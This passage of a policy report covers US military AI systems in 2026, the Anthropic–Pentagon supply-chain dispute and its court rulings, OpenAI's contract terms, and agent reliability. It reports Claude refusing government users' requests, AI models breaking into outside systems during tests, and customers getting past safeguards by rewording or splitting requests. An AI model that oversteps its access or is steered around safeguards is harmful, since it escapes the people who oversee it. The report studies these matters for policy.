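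Google's documentation makes this explanation more likely. CDAO said in June that GenAI.mil includes Gemini Enterprise. According to Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview*, users can make chat agents, which respond to a person, and workflows, which run a series of steps and can start on a schedule. Both can use only the data connections and tools that an administrator has switched on. The guide covers the commercial product, and the military version may lack some of its features. Still, one office could use similar software to make a report drafter, while another could add access to mail and databases and make something close to a general agent.

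Permissions may also differ between offices, or the official may not have known about Agent Designer. One anonymous remark is weak evidence about a portal with more than a million users, but it suggests that at least one enthusiastic user had far fewer connections at work than at home.

The newer products follow the same pattern. ChatGPT Mil offers chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT, which staff can set up for repeated jobs such as filling in travel forms, as Vincent reported. Grok has reusable "playbooks". OpenAI and Pentagon officials said in background talks that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A former defense official said in the same article that the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in and the model could get out before a model joins the portal.

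### What Agent Network gives commanders

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. The January strategy described the project as work on agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning through execution" (Holland & Knight, 2026, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*). According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds".

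The CDAO leads the project with the US military commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Palantir supplies the command-and-control software. Lumbra, a newer company run by veterans and intelligence professionals, supplies "orchestration" software, which coordinates the work of several AI systems.

Suppose a report comes in that an enemy missile launcher has moved. The agents might find the report, check which aircraft are within range and how much fuel they have, and offer the commander three responses before an analyst has opened the file. The Pentagon says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision. That makes clear who gives the order, but not how much the agents narrow the choice beforehand. If they search thousands of reports and present three options, a commander who decides within seconds cannot check what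 they left out.

It is also unclear how far along the system is. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, described it as "warfighting AI at operational scale", but according to the same announcement, it will be tested "throughout development and fielding". The Pentagon did not disclose whether any command had used it in an operation, or whether the agents can change records as well as read them. In testimony in May, Stanley mentioned related work at an earlier stage, including an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative with European Command to automate processes and support decisions.

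### Job training for agents at Army Cyber Command

Army Cyber Command defends the Army's networks and attacks enemy ones. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for work ranging from simple staff processes to hunting for intruders, DefenseScoop reported. About ten people build and train them. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said they train each agent for one of the command's existing jobs, such as developer, data engineer, host analyst or exploitation analyst, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*.

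Eubank described the process in DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The task force builds and trains an agent, then has it run operations in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. People watch what it does and retrain it. Over time, they let it work in the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, where operators check its work before they and the agent start the next task. Eubank said the command based the agents' limits on what human operators had learned, then looked for ways to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". By October, the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. These teams normally consist of human defenders.

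A job involves more than a single task. A host analyst, for example, looks for signs of intrusion on individual computers. An agent in that job might notice a strange login, pull the server's records, search other machines for the same program and write up what it found, choosing each step based on the last. A report summarizer doesn't have to make such choices. However, DefenseScoop described the roles as narrow, and Eubank said the agents were still "basic" and "only allowed to do so much".

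This is the strongest public evidence that an armed force is moving toward general agents, because a named commander described both the work on a live network and the plan to loosen control. Eubank did not say which limits the command had removed, whether the agents could change anything on the live network, or how long they worked between checks. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that the command is constantly refining its oversight, so these details may change often.

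Two other projects go further, but public evidence shows only plans. In Project Griffin, the Army wants agents that change firewall settings and patch software by themselves when an attack moves too fast for people to respond. It asked bidders for a master kill switch, an undo function and an automatic record of every action (SC Media, 2026, *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*). By October 12, the Army had narrowed the proposals from more than 100 companies down to two.

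ECHOTRIBBLE is an early Army program for cyberattacks. In contractor documents obtained by Biddle (*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, 2026), the Army described agents that would move through a foreign network on their own until they found a target, then disable or delete it. Such an agent would have wide access and run unsupervised for long periods, but it would do only one kind of work, so it would be closer to a self-guided weapon than to a staff agent. Like other cyberspace capabilities, it would fall outside Directive 3000.09.

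### The bounded parts of Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, came out of Project Maven, which Google left in 2018. Every combatant command uses it, and Stanley put the number of users at over 50,000 in May 2026. It shows satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and reports on a single map. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

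In a strike, image-recognition software first draws a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. A user then selects the target, and Maven uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result. Each function takes fixed inputs and gives one kind of output, and a person carries the work from one step to the next. This is close to the arrangement of separate services that Drexler proposed.

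Language models are a newer addition to Maven. Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe Maven Threads, which answers questions about uploaded documents, and Maven Agent Studio, which provides "interactive assistants equipped with enterprise-specific information and tools". A third product, Maven Logic, lets people build language-model functions without writing code. In a Palantir example from March 2026, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Manuals and demonstrations are evidence of what the software can do, but not of how often anyone uses it or how long the assistants work alone.

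As Maven expands, its assistants could gain access to more data. By September, the Pentagon was extending Maven to logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgets, and Maven had replaced six to ten older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). An assistant allowed to use all of that data could do most of the work of the agent that arranges forty vehicles.

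### Language models in the Iran campaign

The United States began its campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, in February 2026. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. CSIS counted more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as were possible before Maven. These numbers are for the whole platform, and neither source separates the contribution of language models from that of image recognition or the shared map.

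CSIS establishes that Anthropic's models ran Maven's language functions. According to press reports, US forces used Claude through Maven during the campaign. This is very likely true, because Claude was the only frontier model in Maven when the war began. What Claude did for any particular strike is not public. Michael confirmed in September that all Maven work had moved to other suppliers "months ago", with users now trying ChatGPT and Grok.

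Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the government's mapping agency, said language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action, and find patterns across thousands of detections. Batir left government in 2025, so his account is evidence about the models' purpose, not about the campaign. An unnamed official at the same agency said language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Both statements come from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites. CSIS gives no measurements to support the official's figure.

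Michael said in June that a skilled group of people still develops target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps decide when to strike, given the weather and the positions of US and allied forces. That is hard to reconcile with a platform whose software marks possible targets on a screen. Both accounts could be accurate, though, because Michael may have been referring only to the formal lists that planners prepare before an operation, or may have meant that people make the final choice.

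The public record is consistent with people in the campaign moving quickly through a series of computer-assisted steps and sometimes asking a language model for help. It does not show an agent working for hours by itself, though there could still have been more autonomous uses on classified networks.

### Thirty-three applications in two weeks

The best-described wartime use of AI is at US Transportation Command, which moves troops, cargo and patients around the world. When the Iran campaign began, the command's leaders put data scientists and engineers in the operations center, beside the people running the movements. The team built about 33 applications in the first two weeks, all inside Maven, according to *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, gave the team 24 hours to deliver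 a first working version of each tool, and the team then improved it using users' comments.

One tool read hundreds of pages of incoming State Department cables and flagged those that could affect the command, such as news that a country had restricted flights over its territory. Another tracked aircraft and cargo for 24 hours. When the commander asked each morning what had happened, it produced a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. That summary used to take four or five people hours.

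Each tool Samuelson described does one job and gives its results to a person. Unlike a strictly bounded tool, the cable reader kept working without anyone starting each search. But it could only read and report, and the staff still decided whether to reroute an aircraft.

These applications are good evidence for the view that bounded tools can do the military's work. A busy headquarters had an urgent problem, a platform with broad data and a team of engineers, and it built dozens of small tools instead of asking for a single agent to run everything. The evidence is not conclusive, because the team may have built what was possible in 24 hours, and Samuelson did not claim that the command had considered a general agent and rejected it.

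### The four measures applied

The table applies the four measures of generality to the systems in use or entering service. "Not public" means no official or document has given the information.

| System | Range of tasks | Access to tools and networks | Length of action without a person | Who starts the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil chat | Many | Typed text, uploaded files, web search | Probably seconds to minutes | A user, for each request |
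| GenAI.mil custom agents | Usually one each | Files and data that an administrator allows | Not public; probably minutes | Usually a user, for each session |
| Agent Network | Planning, battle management, targeting options | Intelligence and operational systems | Scans continuously | The agents search; a commander decides |
| Army cyber agents | One job each, with several kinds of task | A sandbox, then part of the Army's network | Not public | Apparently an operator, task by task |
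| Maven image recognition and strike planning | A few fixed functions | Sensor feeds and data on US forces | Detects continuously; waits for a person before a strike | Software flags an object; a user takes each later step |
| Maven language-model assistants | Many | Documents, detections and other Maven data | Not public | A user, in the published examples |
| Transportation Command applications | One each | Cables and movement data in Maven | Up to a day, reading only | Some run continuously; people ask for results |

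GenAI.mil's custom agents, Transportation Command's applications, and Maven's image recognition and strike planning are bounded tools, or nearly so. GenAI.mil's chat handles a wide range of tasks but can do little outside the conversation. Agent Network is moving toward being a general agent through continuous access to many systems, and the Army's cyber agents are moving the same way through broader jobs and looser limits. Maven's assistants could count as either bounded tools or general agents.

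No system in the table clearly combines a wide range of tasks, wide access and long unsupervised runs. Armed forces have bought general models, but most of the uses they have described are narrow. That could change without a new purchase. An administrator could turn a GenAI.mil drafting agent into something close to a staff agent in an afternoon by giving it access to email, a supply database and a schedule.

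### Evidence that would settle the rest

Unlike a count of users or agents, a log of each agent's actions would show whether the armed forces use general agents or bounded tools. It would record which tools the agent called, how long it worked between human approvals, and whether a person, a schedule or another agent started the job. If most of GenAI.mil's agents only read a file and produced text, they would be bounded tools, however many there were. A few hundred agents that ran overnight and changed records in other systems would be stronger evidence that general agents were in use than 100,000 that drafted reports.

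For Agent Network, the useful records would be its permissions and a sample of decisions, including both the options the agents showed commanders and those they discarded. Frequent rejections would suggest that commanders were making real choices rather than approving the agents' choices almost automatically. Army Cyber Command could publish the list of limits it has removed and the longest time an agent has worked on the live network without a check. For the Iran campaign, Maven's logs would presumably show which requests went to a language model and which of its answers reached a strike plan.

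Much of the information about which kind of AI the armed forces use is secret, and some of it may not exist. According to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), an intelligence security official not directly involved in Agent Network said that many Pentagon offices were letting people build their own agents. The official said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

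## Whether a developer can hold a military customer to limits

Anthropic insisted on explicitly banning two military uses, and the Pentagon barred it as a supplier. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and got its contract. Anthropic's dispute led to two conflicting court rulings on how far the government may go in acting against a supplier that sets conditions.

### Two limits and a deadline

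In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, mostly from undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

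In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. From December to early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued mainly from what the company knew about its model. Based on Claude's training and tests, Anthropic did not think it could safely run lethal autonomous warfare, and thought that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

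Michael later told the court that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. He treated this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any such role beyond the usage policy itself, and allowing exceptions makes a ban looser. But Michael had a practical point, because a developer that grants exceptions one at a time becomes part of the decision, and a commander under missile attack doesn't have time to call the company.

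Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon might instead get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Lin noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

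Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

### Two designations under two laws

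A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that bars a supplier's products from Pentagon systems on security grounds. On March 3, Hegseth made the finding under two laws. The first, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions made under it. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on March 9.

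Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. In his view, the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited an Anthropic executive's question about the raid in Venezuela. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the raid. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei another draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

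More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full ban would cost it at least half of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. Government lawyers then took a narrower position than Hegseth had announced. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that they told the California court contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The lawyers said the 2010 law would even allow a contractor to use Claude to help write software for a Pentagon security system.

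Lin suspended the government's measures in the California case on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing military purchases in wartime. The Pentagon's ban on Claude therefore remained in force while both cases continued.

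### The August ruling in California

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond first, and had gone beyond the 2010 law. That law does not authorize the Pentagon to order contractors to drop a supplier from unrelated work.

Her technical findings matter most for the question of limits. She found that once Anthropic supplies a model, it has no access to it and cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. An installed model does not change by itself. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. By the summer, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

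The same facts that cleared Anthropic of planning sabotage also show how little it could do to enforce its rules. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the military used Claude. Claude Gov included a program that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the program could not block anything. If an office had used Claude to track Americans, the company would probably have learned of it from a journalist or a whistleblower.

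The Pentagon still cared enough about these rules to break with a supplier whose work it praised. A written ban can restrain a customer even when the developer isn't watching, because the customer's own lawyers and contractors have to obey it. That may explain why Hegseth wanted the two bans removed even though Anthropic could not police them. He also objected on principle to a supplier setting conditions.

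On the speech claim, Lin relied on what officials wrote and when they wrote it. The limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The government's record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group aligned with Trump, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Lin had not denied that the Pentagon could avoid that uncertainty by choosing another supplier. Her ruling protected Anthropic only from being punished on top of losing the sale, and gave it no right to impose limits on an unwilling customer.

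### The appeals ruling of September 25

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning in most detail. The majority read the 2018 law to mean that a product is a risk if "any person" could "manipulate" how it works and so "deny" the customer one of its functions. This passage of the law does not mention an adversary, and the majority held that the person needs no bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

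Anthropic answered that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". He did not have to reject Lin's finding that an installed model stays the same, because the risk he described came from the next model. The court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

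At least one such case has an ordinary explanation. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin's order shows that the agency was using the commercial version, which was not built for its work, and that Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The episode supports the majority's point that training can block a government user, but it is weak evidence that the block was hard to remove.

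Under the 2018 law, it also matters whether a milder measure would be enough. Katsas wrote that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude. He held that any error in not giving advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had received the government's materials on March 19 and replied, and Hegseth still refused on June 3 to reconsider.

The two courts disagreed most directly about speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints that part of the opinion. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the advocacy had not caused the ban. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract in July 2025 despite years of such advocacy. It also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI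 weapons. It acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term.

Lin had interpreted the events of the same weeks as retaliation for public criticism. The timing alone can't show whether Lin's reading or the majority's is right, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both the refusal and the criticism. Lin also had evidence from a court filing, in which the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk. That weakens the majority's account, though a company that had just signed might have seemed less likely to interfere.

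Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" together with the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In that context, she wrote, the word means deliberate and deceptive subversion and does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She did not decide the speech question because she thought the law had not authorized the ban.

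Her warning applies to OpenAI in particular. OpenAI controls the safety software that screens the military's requests and can update it at any time. Under the majority's definition, this gives OpenAI more power to "deny" a function than Anthropic had, since Anthropic could not change a model once it was installed. The Pentagon's rule that new models should arrive within 30 days adds to every developer's influence, because each new model reflects the developer's latest choices about what to refuse. The ruling leaves the Pentagon to decide which developers' safeguards it will tolerate and doesn't require it to designate anyone.

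On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words described narrower threats. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors may now be more careful about making disputes with the Pentagon public.

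By November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with the California ruling on speech make a rehearing more likely than usual. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower 2010 definition, so both rulings can apply at once.

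### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and published part of the text the next day. The first clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", in line with applicable law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols. The Pentagon decides what its operations require and writes most of its protocols, so the added conditions restrict it very little.

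The clause on weapons bars OpenAI's model from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main such rule, Directive 3000.09, does not prohibit any particular weapon. If a weapon has passed the directive's reviews and is allowed to select its own targets, the clause does not clearly stop the model from directing it. A companion clause on other high-stakes decisions also applies only where existing rules require a person's approval.

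A separate sentence cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, and requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to pass rigorous testing before use. This requirement concerns whether a weapon works as intended, so a thoroughly tested weapon that chose its own targets would satisfy it.

The original text on surveillance barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "consistent with" a list of existing laws. On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened it to forbid intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and specifically the use of commercially bought personal data for this purpose. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

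This is the firmest limit in the published text, because the government can buy such data lawfully and Amodei had centered his case on that gap. But the ban begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids. It also covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, and an agent searching a database of phone locations for one foreign suspect would collect records on thousands of Americans whom nobody had intended to watch.

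OpenAI adds two technical controls. It deploys its models only in the cloud, which keeps them off weapons that have to work without a connection. It also keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, which includes classifiers, programs that sort requests into allowed and forbidden kinds. OpenAI said this would let it verify independently that the military stays within the limits.

Lin's findings support OpenAI's criticism of Anthropic's earlier arrangement, in which the developer could see nothing. It is less clear how much OpenAI can see. A classifier works best when a single request reveals its purpose, but an agent breaks a job into many small steps that each look harmless, such as matching two lists, looking up an address or sorting records by date. To detect surveillance, the classifier would have to follow the whole chain of steps, and OpenAI's cleared staff would need permission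 to examine what it flagged. The government has blacked out the section of the agreement on system oversight.

OpenAI said it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. That threat is weaker after the September ruling. Michael said he feared that Anthropic might cut off a military customer during an operation, and the court has allowed the Pentagon to treat a similar risk as grounds for a ban.

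### Whether a contract can freeze the law

If a contract defines its limits by reference to the law, loosening the law also loosens the limits. OpenAI said that its contract avoids this by referring to laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote in reply to a question on social media that "applicable law" was intended to mean the law at the time of signing.

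Howard and Versweyveld (2026) replied in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published text does not freeze the law. Courts normally judge an act by the law in force when it occurs. Companies that want to fix the law at a certain date write a "freezing clause", mostly in international investment contracts, and the published text has none. Howard and Versweyveld read the sentence about Directive 3000.09 as describing current policy without committing the Pentagon to anything.

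They also cited more than a century of Supreme Court rulings. In 1871, a railroad gave an injured couple named Mottley free travel for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court held in 1911 that the railroad no longer had to honor the promise. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had contracts requiring them to follow "applicable" regulations. Regulators had promised them favorable accounting rules, which Congress then abolished. The Court held that the word "applicable" covered future rules as well as those in force at signing.

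These cases prove less than Howard and Versweyveld claim. The Mottleys lost because a new law made the railroad's promise illegal to keep. OpenAI is worried about the reverse, a new policy that permits more. If the Pentagon rewrote its directive to allow a new kind of weapon, it could still lawfully keep a promise not to use OpenAI's model in one. The savings banks in *Winstar* won because the Court held the government liable for breaking its promise, even though Congress was free to change the rules. A contract cannot stop Congress from legislating, but it can bind a customer to do less than the law allows, as Anthropic's two bans did.

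Their reading of OpenAI's text is much stronger than their account of the history. The weapons clause depends on what "Department policy" requires but gives no date for that policy, and the only sentence with a date is about testing. Mulligan's statement shows what OpenAI meant, but a court would start with the contract's words, and the Pentagon has not publicly confirmed that it shares her reading. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee who had called most of the wording after "all lawful" window dressing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants. President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in June, less than four months after OpenAI signed.

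OpenAI released only part of its contract, and the rest could contain a freezing clause. Howard and Versweyveld thought this unlikely, since a company defending its terms would presumably publish the best ones. They wrote on the day OpenAI announced the new surveillance text. Their objection is about weapons and applies less well to the surveillance text, whose ban on using purchased data forbids a specific practice, as Anthropic's bans did.

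### "Minimal refusal rates"

A model's training can limit a customer even when the contract does not, because the model may refuse requests. The Pentagon tried to address this in its contract with OpenAI. The Intercept obtained a version of the agreement, labeled P00003, through its lawsuit. That version required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

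OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the Pentagon had proposed the language, OpenAI had rejected it, and the signed contract did not include it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase did not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's conduct makes the denial harder to accept without further evidence. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is labeled a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of P00003. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not final and promised the correct one, but gave no date.

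Both parties to the contract now give the same account, and a records office can easily release the wrong file. But they could settle the matter by publishing one page, and had not done so when The Intercept reported the story in September. According to both the papers and OpenAI's explanation, the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refuses. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the phrase. Bliss's denial covers only active contracts, so it would be accurate even if an earlier version had contained the phrase.

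Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. It could also describe a model trained to answer an army engineer's questions about explosives but still refuse to help track Americans. OpenAI said in February that it would not give the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off". A refusal rate is a poor target in any case, because a model could reach a very low rate by answering requests it ought to refuse along with routine questions.

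### Who can change a limit, and who can see a breach

Suppose an office uses its vehicle-finding agent to search a location database for forty people. Four kinds of limit could stop this, and they differ in who can remove them and who would notice a violation.

| Kind of limit | Who can change it | Who can see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer, alone and at any time | The customer; the developer only if it can see the use |
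| Contract | Both sides together, but the Pentagon alone where the terms depend on its own policy | The customer; the developer if the contract gives it records or staff on site |
| Technical safeguard | The developer, by retraining the model or changing its filters | Whoever runs the system and reads its logs |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or Congress alone by overriding a veto | Inspectors, congressional committees and courts, if they get the information |

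A usage policy is the easiest of the four to remove. OpenAI deleted its military ban overnight in January 2024, and a contract clause permitting any lawful use overrides whatever policy remains. A contract is more durable because neither side can rewrite it alone. But it covers only one supplier, so a customer with several can take a forbidden job to another. By the time of the rulings, the Pentagon was already replacing Claude.

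Of the four limits, only technical safeguards can stop a breach while it is happening, but they also depend most on who controls the machines. The developer can watch and intervene on a commercial cloud but may be able to do neither on a classified network, as Anthropic's case shows. That leaves only what the model learned in training, which customers can sometimes get around by rewording a request or splitting it into steps. Safeguards can also block lawful work that the developer never meant to forbid.

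Only a statute covers every supplier and every model, including models the military builds itself. Michael's objection that nobody elected the companies also wouldn't apply, because elected representatives would have written the limits. But a statute is slow to pass, and it does nothing about a breach that stays secret.

Legal, contractual and technical limits work better together. A statute could forbid using bought data to track Americans, and contracts could require the Pentagon to log every agent's actions. Software could search the logs for suspicious chains of queries, and an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, could review the results. Neither company's published arrangement includes such a reviewer, since OpenAI's terms rely on the developer to check the customer and Anthropic's relied on the customer to check itself.

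### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report what it does with autonomous weapons. The defense act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. Congress should therefore learn of a looser directive, but only after the Pentagon has adopted it. The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. It also states as policy that AI should not weaken the principle of human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. As Senator Warren wrote in July, no law bans lethal autonomous weapons.

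Surveillance law has a similar gap. The statutes cited in OpenAI's contract date from 1947 and 1978, long before companies sold location records from phones. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying many such records without a court order. The Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended.

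The defense bill for fiscal 2027 is the most direct attempt to put limits on military AI into law. The Senate panel's draft, which the Arms Control Association described as regulating weapons but largely favoring agents, could write at least part of Anthropic's limit on weapons into law. It would do much less about Anthropic's other limit, on surveillance of Americans, because surveillance doesn't require a weapon. The draft has no legal force until both chambers agree on a text and the president signs it, and this president has ordered the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced models faster.

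Congress could also protect developers that set conditions by amending the 2018 law's definition of supply-chain risk, on which the D.C. Circuit based its ruling. If the definition covered only hostile or deceptive acts, as Henderson already reads it, the Pentagon could still refuse a developer's terms but could not label the developer a security threat for setting them.

If "lawful" means lawful at the time of use, as Howard and Versweyveld argue, a new ban passed by Congress would apply at once under every contract that allows all lawful uses, and no developer would have to negotiate it. Someone would still have to find out when an agent broke the ban, and the logs that would show this are on networks the Pentagon controls.

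## Whether the agents are reliable enough for military work

Public evidence does not yet show that AI agents are reliable enough to plan military operations without close checking. In simulations, language models have chosen unlawful targets and given different answers to the same question. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside systems during tests. There is some evidence that agents save planners time without lowering the quality of their work, but the company that sells the agents made it public. Hegseth's strategy put speed ahead of perfect alignment, so it matters how often the agents fail and whether people notice the failures.

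### Simulated strikes on hospitals and power plants

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how often language models choose targets that the laws of war protect. Drinkall adapted the code from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues that started much of this research.

Each simulation is an air war among six invented countries, with one language model playing all six. In each of 14 turns, every country picks up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen are moves short of a strike, such as diplomatic messages and cyber operations. The other 15 are strikes, split evenly among military targets, "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power plants, and civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, with ten set in the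 South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
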